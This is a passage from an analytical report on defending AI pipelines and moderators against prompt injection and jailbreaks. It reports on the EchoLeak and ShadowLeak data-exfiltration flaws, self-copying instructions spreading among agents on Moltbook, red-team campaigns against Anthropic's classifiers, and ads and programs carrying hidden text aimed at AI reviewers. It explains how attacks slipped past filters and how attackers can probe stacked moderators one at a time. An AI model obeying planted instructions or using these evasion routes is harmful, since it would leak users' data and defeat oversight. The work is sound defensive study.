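*S* is the probability that an attack succeeds, *m* is a message and *e* is the handoff it crosses. *B* equals 1 if the message obeys the relevant security rule, such as keeping outside text separate from instructions, and 0 if it breaks the rule. The model affects *S* because it writes the messages. A model that ignores a planted instruction writes different messages from one that obeys it, and so gives a different *S*. The paper concludes that changing the model leaves *S* unchanged, since the model does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. But the formula omits the model by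 assumption, so it cannot prove that the model is unimportant.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Twenty tasks, three versions, four attacks and three models make 720 runs, but the paper reports 1,080. Thirty tasks would explain both that total and the 90 runs without an attack. It also calls planted instructions the most effective attack, although they had the lowest success rates.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. In the Trajectory Labs test, when there was no moderator, prompt injection succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the Claude models. That test used newer models working as coding agents, so it does not directly contradict the pipeline experiment, which found only small differences between models. But it is risky to assume that the differences would be as small elsewhere.

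In the experiment, models from three companies all failed in most runs, so switching between them would not have secured this pipeline. It also had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, which checked the work for compliance with the plan, consistency and confidence. According to Bappy and colleagues, nothing in the pipeline established where a message had come from. An operator who adds another reviewing agent without telling it where messages come from may get little extra protection.

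### Stored text and the EchoLeak flaw

A store lets an attacker act long before the victim arrives, and a single stored text can reach many victims.

As an example with invented figures, the assistant might retrieve the hostile review in 20% of conversations about tents and obey it in 10% of those cases, and the output filter might pass 95% of the resulting answers. The chance that a shopper hears of the false recall is then

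0.20 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.019

or 19 conversations in every thousand. Each rate has to come from texts that got past the earlier steps, because moderators often miss the same things. The review moderator's miss rate is absent from the calculation because that moderator judged the review only once. A better review moderator makes it less likely that the review enters the store at all, but once the review is there, the 19 conversations per thousand stay the same until someone removes it.

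EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how stored text can cause a data leak. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack, demonstrated by researchers at Aim Security, that began with an ordinary-looking email. The email stayed in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed its hidden instructions and put confidential information into the answer. The employee's software automatically sent that information to the attacker when it displayed the answer. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

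The attack got past several safeguards in turn. A classifier that looks for prompt injection failed to recognise the email as an attack, and a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed the link the attack used. A final restriction allowed the display to load content only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Approving the service therefore meant allowing every request through it, safe or not. A developer might make a similar mistake by treating the shop's approved reviews as safe for its assistant.

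Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the main repair to May, after some initial work in the spring, and Microsoft's public advisory to 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak showed that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but it has no known victims.

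*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, officially numbered CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database, which catalogues security flaws, rated it 7.5. It reports that both agreed an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

Copilot was still vulnerable to a similar attack after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that the security company Varonis had combined three bugs in Copilot's search feature into an attack called SearchLeak. A single click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft says it has fully fixed this flaw too. Both attacks combined access to private data with a way to send it out. An operator can look for that combination on the map without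 knowing which bug might connect the two.

The software that displays an answer needs its own row in the table, because it may send data without the user's knowledge. The shop's original table ended with the shopper, but if the chat page loads images or previews links, the trace has to continue into the shopper's browser. Requests may also come from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in 2025. A hostile email could make the agent send inbox data directly from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring only its employees' computers might have seen nothing.

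### Text that gets its readers to copy it

The shop's assistant can spread the false recall to shoppers, but it cannot publish new reviews. Suppose the shop added a tool that drafts reviews for customers and reads recent reviews to match their style. An attacker could post a review containing an instruction for the tool to copy that same instruction into every draft. Some customers would post the draft without reading it closely, and each new review would influence further drafts.

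Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a much larger setting for this kind of spread. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that can give them access to a person's files, passwords and online accounts. Moltbook encourages agents to check in every 30 minutes, so they regularly read strangers' posts and may reply. Meta bought the site on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a public dataset.

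Several groups have measured how much of this text is hostile or manipulative. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 12.88% manipulative, 3.7% toxic and 1.48% malicious. The total was 18.28%, including a few posts that received no specific label. The manipulative category covers pressure tactics such as false authority and urgency, and human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category. The malicious category is more reliable because a security expert checked the flagged posts, which included attempts to steal passwords and to make agents run commands.

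*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a higher rate from Jiang and colleagues, who found 27% of about 44,000 posts harmful. They defined manipulation much as 10a Labs did, so the gap may be due more to which posts were chosen or how they were labelled. A few accounts can also distort such rates. 10a Labs found that two accounts, probably controlled by one person, produced 7,179 spam posts in one day. If the classifier flagged all of them, they made up about a sixth of the posts it labelled harmful.

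*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained instructions that might lead another agent to act, but it identified them with a word list, which would also catch harmless technical advice. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classified 31.9% of attacks as social engineering, which means persuading or deceiving the reader, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. A moderator that looked only for obvious injected commands would miss most of the attacks in that sample. The paper also found that hostile posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones.

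Agents on Moltbook did little to stop such posts from spreading. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that they almost never voted posts down, and found no evidence that they enforced community rules. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a more favourable finding that posts containing instructions were more likely than others to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. But a warning leaves the original post in place, and an agent may read the post without reading the replies.

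Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* comes closer than any of these rates to showing how many agents obeyed what they read. Zenity, a security company, published posts that encouraged agents to follow a harmless link, and in less than a week it counted visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. The number of addresses is only a rough estimate of the number of agents, and following a link is far less serious than revealing a password. Zenity also saw other accounts republish variations of its posts, which is the best available evidence from Moltbook that text can spread by copying.

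That evidence is hard to interpret because people may have been behind some of the copying. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents. Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Wiz also found an open database through which outsiders could alter live posts, so even a strict check at submission would have missed text changed afterwards. Moltbook fixed this after Wiz reported it.

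In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. According to *MoltNet*, the analysis traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people. 10a Labs takes a middle position it calls "delegated agency". People write the files that set an agent's personality and goals, but the agent then posts and replies without anyone approving each message.

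The dispute continued into October 2026. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the Moltbook posts in its sample from June to September, up from 6% in the site's early, viral period. Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents but had linked only 7.3% of them to a verified owner. Exame concludes that the activity is heavily automated, but this does not show that the agents choose what to post.

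Who wrote a hostile post makes little difference to the danger it poses to an agent that reads it, but it matters more to the site's operator. Suspending accounts could end the campaign if a few people are using them to repost the text, but suspending the original author achieves little if independent agents are copying the text because it contains instructions to do so.

### The arithmetic of spread

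Whether copying spreads or dies out depends on how many new copies each post leads to on average. If 20 agents read each post and 10% of them copy it, each post leads to 20 × 0.10 = 2 more, so the number of new copies doubles every round. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. An outbreak tends to grow when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

Now suppose a filter stops 60% of copies before publication. In general,

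*R* = *n* × *c* × (1 − *f*)

where *n* is the number of readers, *c* is the share that try to copy the text and *f* is the share of copies that the filter stops. Here *R* = 20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.8. Counting the original post, an outbreak has an average total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies

The filter can therefore contain the outbreak even though it misses 40% of copies. It needs to stop more than half of all copies to bring *R* below 1, and small improvements near that point have large effects. A filter that stops 55% leaves an average of ten copies, twice as many as one that stops 60%.

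An average of 20 readers per post can hide large differences between posts. If 99 posts have ten readers each and one has 1,010, the average is still 20, but the popular post alone would lead to about 101 attempts to copy it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found such unequal activity and popularity among about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. Most hostile posts on such a site may die out immediately while a few spread widely, so an operator should give extra attention to posts with many readers.

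The calculation also assumes that the filter has an independent chance of catching each copy. But if a fixed filter computes the same probability of a violation for identical copies and compares it with the same threshold, a text that passes once will pass every time. A measured catch rate of 60% then means that the filter blocks every copy of six out of ten hostile texts and lets the other four spread as if there were no filter.

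The table compares the two cases for a text that has already got through once.

| Round | New copies if the filter stops each copy with 60% probability | New copies if the filter always passes this text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 32 |
| Total | 3.7 | 63 |

If attackers submit ten different texts, four get through initially in both cases. After five rounds, the filter that decides afresh each time has let through about 15 copies in all, and the fixed filter has let through 252. Both filters have the same catch rate on a test set of hostile texts, so an operator cannot tell from that rate alone whether a filter will contain an outbreak. Growth under the fixed filter would eventually slow as the text ran out of new readers, but that limit depends on the size of the network, not on the filter.

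Agents may also reword a text as they copy it, which gives the filter another chance to catch it, but the filter will probably judge similar versions similarly. If it gives the original a 0.2 probability of breaking the rules and blocks texts at 0.5, a slightly different version might score 0.25 and pass as well. Only versions that score below 0.5 go on to produce more copies, so over several rounds the surviving text may become harder for that filter to catch, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

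Duplicate detection can help against exact copies. Moltbook suspended one of Zenity's accounts for posting the same text twice, but varied versions of the posts still got through. In the shop, a duplicate check could find a long instruction that appears in several supposedly independent reviews, although the shop would have to exempt short phrases such as "great tent". The check would complement the review moderator, because an attacker who rewords the instruction to avoid a match gives the moderator a new text to judge.

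When someone reports a hostile text, the operator can also block that specific text, which reduces its *R* to zero for exact copies. But by the third round in the table, the text that always passes already has 15 copies. Blocking new copies does not remove those 15, so the shop's assistant will keep retrieving them until the shop deletes them.

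## Choosing moderators that do not fail together

The camping shop could add a second moderator to catch hostile reviews that its review moderator passes. How much this helps depends more on which attacks the new moderator misses than on how many. If both moderators miss the same 5% of attacks, the second adds nothing. A moderator that misses half of all attacks can still help if it catches most of those that get past the existing one.

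Suppose the shop rejects a review when either moderator objects, so an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If one moderator misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and the other misses a share *p*₂, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation of their misses. To measure ρ, the shop sends the same attacks to both moderators and records a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The correlation between the two lists is ρ. It is zero if the misses are independent, and positive if an attack that gets past one moderator is more likely than average to get past the other.

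If a shop screens reviews with two moderators that each miss 10% of attacks independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if both always miss the same 8%, the joint miss rate is about 8%, and their misses have a correlation (ρ) of about 0.78. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first moderator lets 100 through. An independent second moderator would stop 90 of those, but one with overlapping misses would stop only about 20. The shop pays for the second check either way, and every harmless review has two chances of being flagged by mistake.

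The correlation can be misleading when the moderators have very different miss rates. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 50%, including everything the stronger one misses, ρ is only 0.33 even though the weaker moderator adds no protection. An operator comparing candidates should therefore also measure what share of the current moderator's misses each candidate would catch.

All these rates describe a fixed set of test attacks, but real attackers choose what to send. Suppose the 8% of attacks that both moderators miss are all in a language that neither handles well. An attacker who notices this can write every review in that language and succeed almost every time, even though the joint miss rate on the test set is still 8%.

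Attackers can also keep trying. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A shop that suspends an account after five tries reduces this to about 5% per account. Only a substantially different text is likely to count as an independent try.

### Measuring the overlap

Security guides often recommend layers of safeguards on the assumption that each will catch what the others miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this assumption with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. One was a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter language model that judges messages and answers. The others were two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, a prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that compares the chat model's answers to slightly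 altered copies of a message.

An automated attack that tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 65% against the method using altered copies, and 3% against the guard model. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked combinations of safeguards.

| Combination | Attack success rate | Prediction from separate tests | Best safeguard alone |
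|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One probe and the refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| One text filter and the altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how well combinations of safeguards would work by attacking each safeguard separately and counting the requests on which every attack succeeded. The predictions were too optimistic for every combination without the guard model. No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone.

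Some of the gap probably comes from chance in the attack itself. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the unprotected model, successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, two such runs would both succeed on about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67% of requests. Combining separate tests would therefore show attack success falling from 74% to 67% even if no defence had been added. To avoid this error, an operator should send the same attacks to both moderators and then attack the whole chain.

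Two safeguards can also be highly correlated without sharing a flaw. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, about the same as between repeated attacks on the unprotected model. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and accounting for this difference removed 71% of the average correlation.

The guard model was also weaker against a different attacker. When another language model rewrote the attacks, 19% got past the guard, although this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts. Newer models may produce very different figures, but the experiment still gives operators a reason to check whether one moderator blocks nearly all the attacks before paying for the rest.

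### Same or different base models

One attack is more likely to work on both the chat model and the moderator if they are built from the same language model. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), written for the security company HiddenLayer, reports that a single attack can defeat both a chat model and a judge built on the same type of model.

Moderators from different companies may have the same or related base models. Kim (2026) notes in *Defensive M2S* that NVIDIA built its Nemotron Safety Guard on Meta's Llama 3.1, and that Llama Guard 3 also comes from the Llama 3 family. An operator who pairs them may get less variety than expected, so the map of the chain should record each moderator's base model as well as its supplier.

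*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they come from the same company, share a base architecture or have similar sizes. But large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Using a different supplier is therefore a reasonable start, but it may help least when an operator is choosing among the best models.

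On one leaderboard in that study, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure does not apply to moderators that only allow or block, because two moderators that wrongly allow the same review always give the same answer. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong about the same text. In the study, correlated errors also distorted evaluations that used one model's answers as the answer key. If the shop labels its test reviews with a language model, it may overlook attacks that the model and both moderators miss.

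Moderators can also work together without each being able to block a text. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA system that chooses one moderator for each text. All moderators start with equal weight, and the system chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. When feedback shows that a moderator was wrong, the system multiplies its weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss measures the size of the error and η controls how fast the system learns.

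Ghosh and colleagues used an η of 0.05. At that value, if each error has a loss of 1, a moderator that has made 20 more errors than its only rival has about 37% of the rival's weight, and the system chooses it about 27% of the time. One version adds randomness to the weights, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which moderator judged a text.

This method helps an operator find the better moderator, but it doesn't multiply the moderators' miss rates together, because the system consults only one moderator for each input. If two moderators each miss 10% of attacks, the system also misses 10%. The method depends on good feedback, too. Ghosh and colleagues expected a compliance team to provide it in practice, but used GPT-4 in their experiment. The system therefore learned to favour moderators that agreed with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 was wrong.

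### How much of the conversation to read

A moderator cannot detect an attack if the evidence is missing from the text it checks. If someone spreads a harmful request over ten messages that each look harmless, a moderator that checks only the latest message is unlikely to detect it. Checking the whole conversation takes more computation as the conversation grows.

Kim tested a way to reduce the text a moderator has to process by keeping the user's messages and discarding the chat model's answers. He trained three moderators on 779 conversations, either in full or as a compressed list of the user's messages, and tested them on 2,037 multi-message attacks. Compression reduced the average text from about 3,100 tokens to about 175 when the list used bullets or numbers, and to nearly 290 when it was formatted like computer code. The table shows the share of attacks that each moderator caught.

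| Moderator | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Only Qwen3Guard improved, and only with bullets. Its performance fell by 60 percentage points when the bullets were replaced with numbers, although the words stayed the same. A moderator that depends so much on punctuation may be reacting to the format of the text it was trained on as well as to the content of the messages.

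The improvement is doubtful. Qwen3Guard caught exactly 54.9% of attacks in all three training runs with full conversations, while results for every other combination varied between runs, so something may have gone wrong with that training. Kim also reports no false-alarm rates for the main test, and a moderator could catch 93.8% of attacks by flagging almost everything. In a smaller test that included harmless conversations, Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks with each format and raised false alarms on 1% to 2% of the harmless ones.

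Discarding the answers can also remove evidence that the chat model has begun to comply with a harmful request. Kim acknowledges this risk, and did not test the method against attackers who knew about the compression. An operator considering this method should test the exact combination of moderator and format on both harmful and harmless conversations.

Giving a moderator more context can also cause errors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of moderators in Southeast Asian languages, found that moderators are more likely to label an answer harmful when the question is harmful, whatever the answer contains. If a shopper asks how to hurt someone with stove fuel and the assistant refuses, a moderator that reads the whole exchange might therefore block the refusal.

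*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the same error in an output filter that also reads the question. The filter also made the opposite error, failing to catch answers that began with a refusal and then complied. To reduce false alarms, the developers first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered the share of harmful answers caught by 17 percentage points, because the filter had started to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same question, similar in wording and length, so the filter had to learn from what the answer offered.

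### From separate filters to an exchange classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show what separate filters can miss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which the company built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main target was the *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The researchers reasoned that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is less dangerous.

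The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should permit and block. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes examples of both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, adds known jailbreak techniques and trains the classifiers on the result. Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

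The original system had an input filter that read only the user's message and an output filter that read only Claude's answer. After each token, the output filter estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the service stopped the answer as soon as the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

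One report seemed successful at first, but it had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the answer. The prototype was also far too strict for normal use, since it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

Sharma and colleagues measured each filter's contribution on a sample of the testers' prompts. With only Claude's ordinary safety training, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter was a useful complement to the input filter because it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

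A later version used smaller classifiers and more examples of permitted content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of both generations, reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the original generation.

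Further testing showed that attackers could evade the separate filters by hiding the harmful meaning in the connection between a message and its answer, so that each looked harmless alone. These disguises also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of PhD-level science questions, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find disguises that did less damage to the answers.

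A single exchange classifier replaced both filters. It reads the user's message, then checks Claude's answer together with that message, a small batch of tokens at a time, as Claude writes. It needed no new kind of training, since the existing input filter also worked as an exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran new red-teaming campaigns, in which people attacked each system for a reward. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, but it needed 50% more computing.

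At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The stronger argument for the exchange classifier is that it has access to evidence that the separate filters lacked.

### A cheap first stage

Anthropic reduced the cost with the layered arrangement mentioned earlier, a *cascade* of a cheap screening classifier and a stronger one. An attack gets through if either classifier misses it. If the screening classifier misses 2% of attacks and the stronger one misses 10% of those it receives, the total miss rate is

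0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118

or 11.8%. A cascade therefore saves money but cannot catch anything that the stronger classifier would miss if it read everything. The operator should make the screening classifier very suspicious, so that it passes on nearly every attack along with many harmless exchanges. Users do not notice most of its false alarms, because they lead to another check instead of a refusal.

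In the January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++, the first cascade used a screening classifier about one-third the size of the stronger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to the stronger one. If compute is proportional to size, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times as much compute as running the stronger classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, by a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier exchange classifier, but much of it came from newer models and more efficient software.

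### Probes on internal activity

The final system replaces the screening classifier with a probe that reads Claude's internal activity while Claude writes. Claude already computes this activity, so the probe adds very little computation. At each token, the probe multiplies every activity value by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

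Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. A single alarming word could make a simple probe stop a harmless answer, so Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 tokens. The training labels also described whole conversations, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. Anthropic instead gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that harmless openings had little effect on training while confident false alarms were still penalised heavily.

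In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining these two different kinds of detector, which use different evidence, worked better than either alone and better than combining two separate classifiers. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were also less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, even though all of them learned from similar examples.

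The probe in production monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is the score in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% probability of harm. For example, if the probe gives 30% and the classifier gives 90%, their log-odds are −0.85 and 2.20. The combined score is 0.52, or about 63%, which is above 50% because the classifier's log-odds are further from 0 than the probe's.

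The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The vulnerability rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, and the cost is relative to that of the separate filters.

| System | Attempts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerability rate | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
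| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It measured the refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the classifiers recorded verdicts without acting on them.

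The probe clearly reduced the cost, but the evidence that it made the system safer is weaker. The system with the probe had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, there would have been between one and two, so the difference is weak evidence. The three systems that used exchange classifiers had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined, less than half the rate of the separate filters. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange improves safety, although Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns.

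Anthropic presents the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as a large fall from the 2025 version's 0.38%. But in the table, Anthropic's implementation of the separate filters has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more often than the other two systems with exchange classifiers. Its main advantage over those two is that it needs less computation.

Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against the cascade that had no probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The final campaign's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who took part.

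Government testers have also attacked the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed those models. Anthropic says the findings helped it improve its defences. Cunningham and colleagues thank both bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

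Anthropic argues that a probe is hard to fool because an attacker has less control over Claude's internal activity than over its answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that this does not apply to every probe. One of theirs caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the 100 that the automated attack had optimised. On Llama 2, a chat model with stronger safety training, it caught 49% of the optimised requests. Their probe read one layer of the model and only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's reads every layer and follows the answer as it develops. In Anthropic's own tests, reading fewer layers made the probe worse. An operator should therefore test a probe against attackers who know about it before letting it decide what a stronger classifier reads.

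### Refusals that look the same

Suppose the shop's input filter replies "message blocked", its output filter replies "answer withheld" and the assistant writes its own apology. An attacker can tell from the reply which component blocked the attempt, and work on getting past that one alone. If all three give the same refusal, the attacker learns only that the attempt failed.

Hiding which moderator objected can make an attack much harder. Suppose two independent moderators each have a 1% chance of missing any new attempt. An attacker who learns which moderator objected might need about 100 tries to get past one and another 100 to get past the other. An attacker who learns nothing until an attempt gets past both needs an average of 1/(0.01 × 0.01) = 10,000 tries. The figure of 200 tries is the worst case for the shop, since changes that fool one moderator may alert the other. But Alotaibi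 and Ahmed cite research in which attackers did defeat a series of safeguards one stage at a time.

Even if all refusals use the same wording, other signs can reveal which component refused. An input filter refuses before the answer begins, while a streaming output filter may cut the answer off halfway. Error codes or response times can also reveal the component. The shop could hide the cut-off by holding each answer until the output filter has finished, but shoppers would then wait longer.

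A uniform refusal also leaves honest customers knowing less about what went wrong. The shop should privately record which component triggered the refusal and why, so that staff can handle complaints and correct errors. Testers may need to see those records too. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic told its testers how the system worked and which of their answers had succeeded, so its results did not depend on keeping the design secret.

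## Shielding a moderator from the content it judges

People who submit a post, advert or program for approval can include text meant for the moderator, and they have a reason to do so if the content would otherwise be blocked. One attacker did this in the scam advert for "military glasses". Unit 42 reported the advert in December 2025 and published a full analysis in March 2026. It was on a live page with made-up customer comments and a discount button that led to a shop on another site. Unit 42 found in the page's code 24 attempts to influence an automated reviewer, hidden in different ways so that one might get through if the others failed.

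A script assembled some of this text after the page had loaded, in some cases after a delay. A scanner that reads only the page's original code, or checks the page too early, would miss it.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed advert checker, but many retellings claim that the attack worked. Unit 42 contributes to the mistake by calling the case a "bypass" in its heading. It also rated this type of attack as high in severity, but its ratings are based on the attacker's aim, regardless of whether the attack works.

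### Misleading comments in malicious programs

Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for its customers, has tested how moderators respond to text addressed to them. In March 2026 its researchers found customers' programs containing thousands of lines of comments addressed to an AI reviewer. Comments are notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program, so an attacker can add them without changing what the program does.

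Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers inserted different numbers of misleading comments into 100 programs that they had already confirmed to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven language models to judge the programs, making 18,400 requests in all. According to SecurityBrief, they recorded confidence scores and "unknown" responses as well as verdicts.

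| Programs judged | Share detected as malicious |
|---|---|
| No added comments | 67.3% on average |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% on average |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Adding a few comments made the models miss more programs, while adding a great many usually made them more likely to flag programs. The effect varied between models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the programs without added comments and 67% with 20, while another reached its highest rate, 91%, with 1,000. One of the flagship models rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000 comments. The language of the comments also mattered. One model's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher when the comments were in Russian.

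The averages for different shares of comments may partly reflect file size. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models missed most large files regardless of their comments. Files that were more than a quarter comments were probably small, and the models caught nearly all small files anyway. The fall from 90% to 67% in a single model is better evidence that comments can mislead a moderator, because it does not depend on comparing large files with small ones.

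File size had a much larger effect than the comments. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read a file over 3 MB in full. Cloudflare shortened 47 of the programs to fit, and the models may have missed some of these because the shortening removed the malicious code. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines from harmless software libraries surrounded it.

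When given 1,000 or more comments, some flagship models returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare left unusable responses out of its figures for comment shares, so the 99% in the table covers only requests that produced a verdict. If a tenth of requests had produced no verdict, the models would have caught about 89% of the programs, and the outcome for that tenth would have depended on what the operator does when no verdict arrives.

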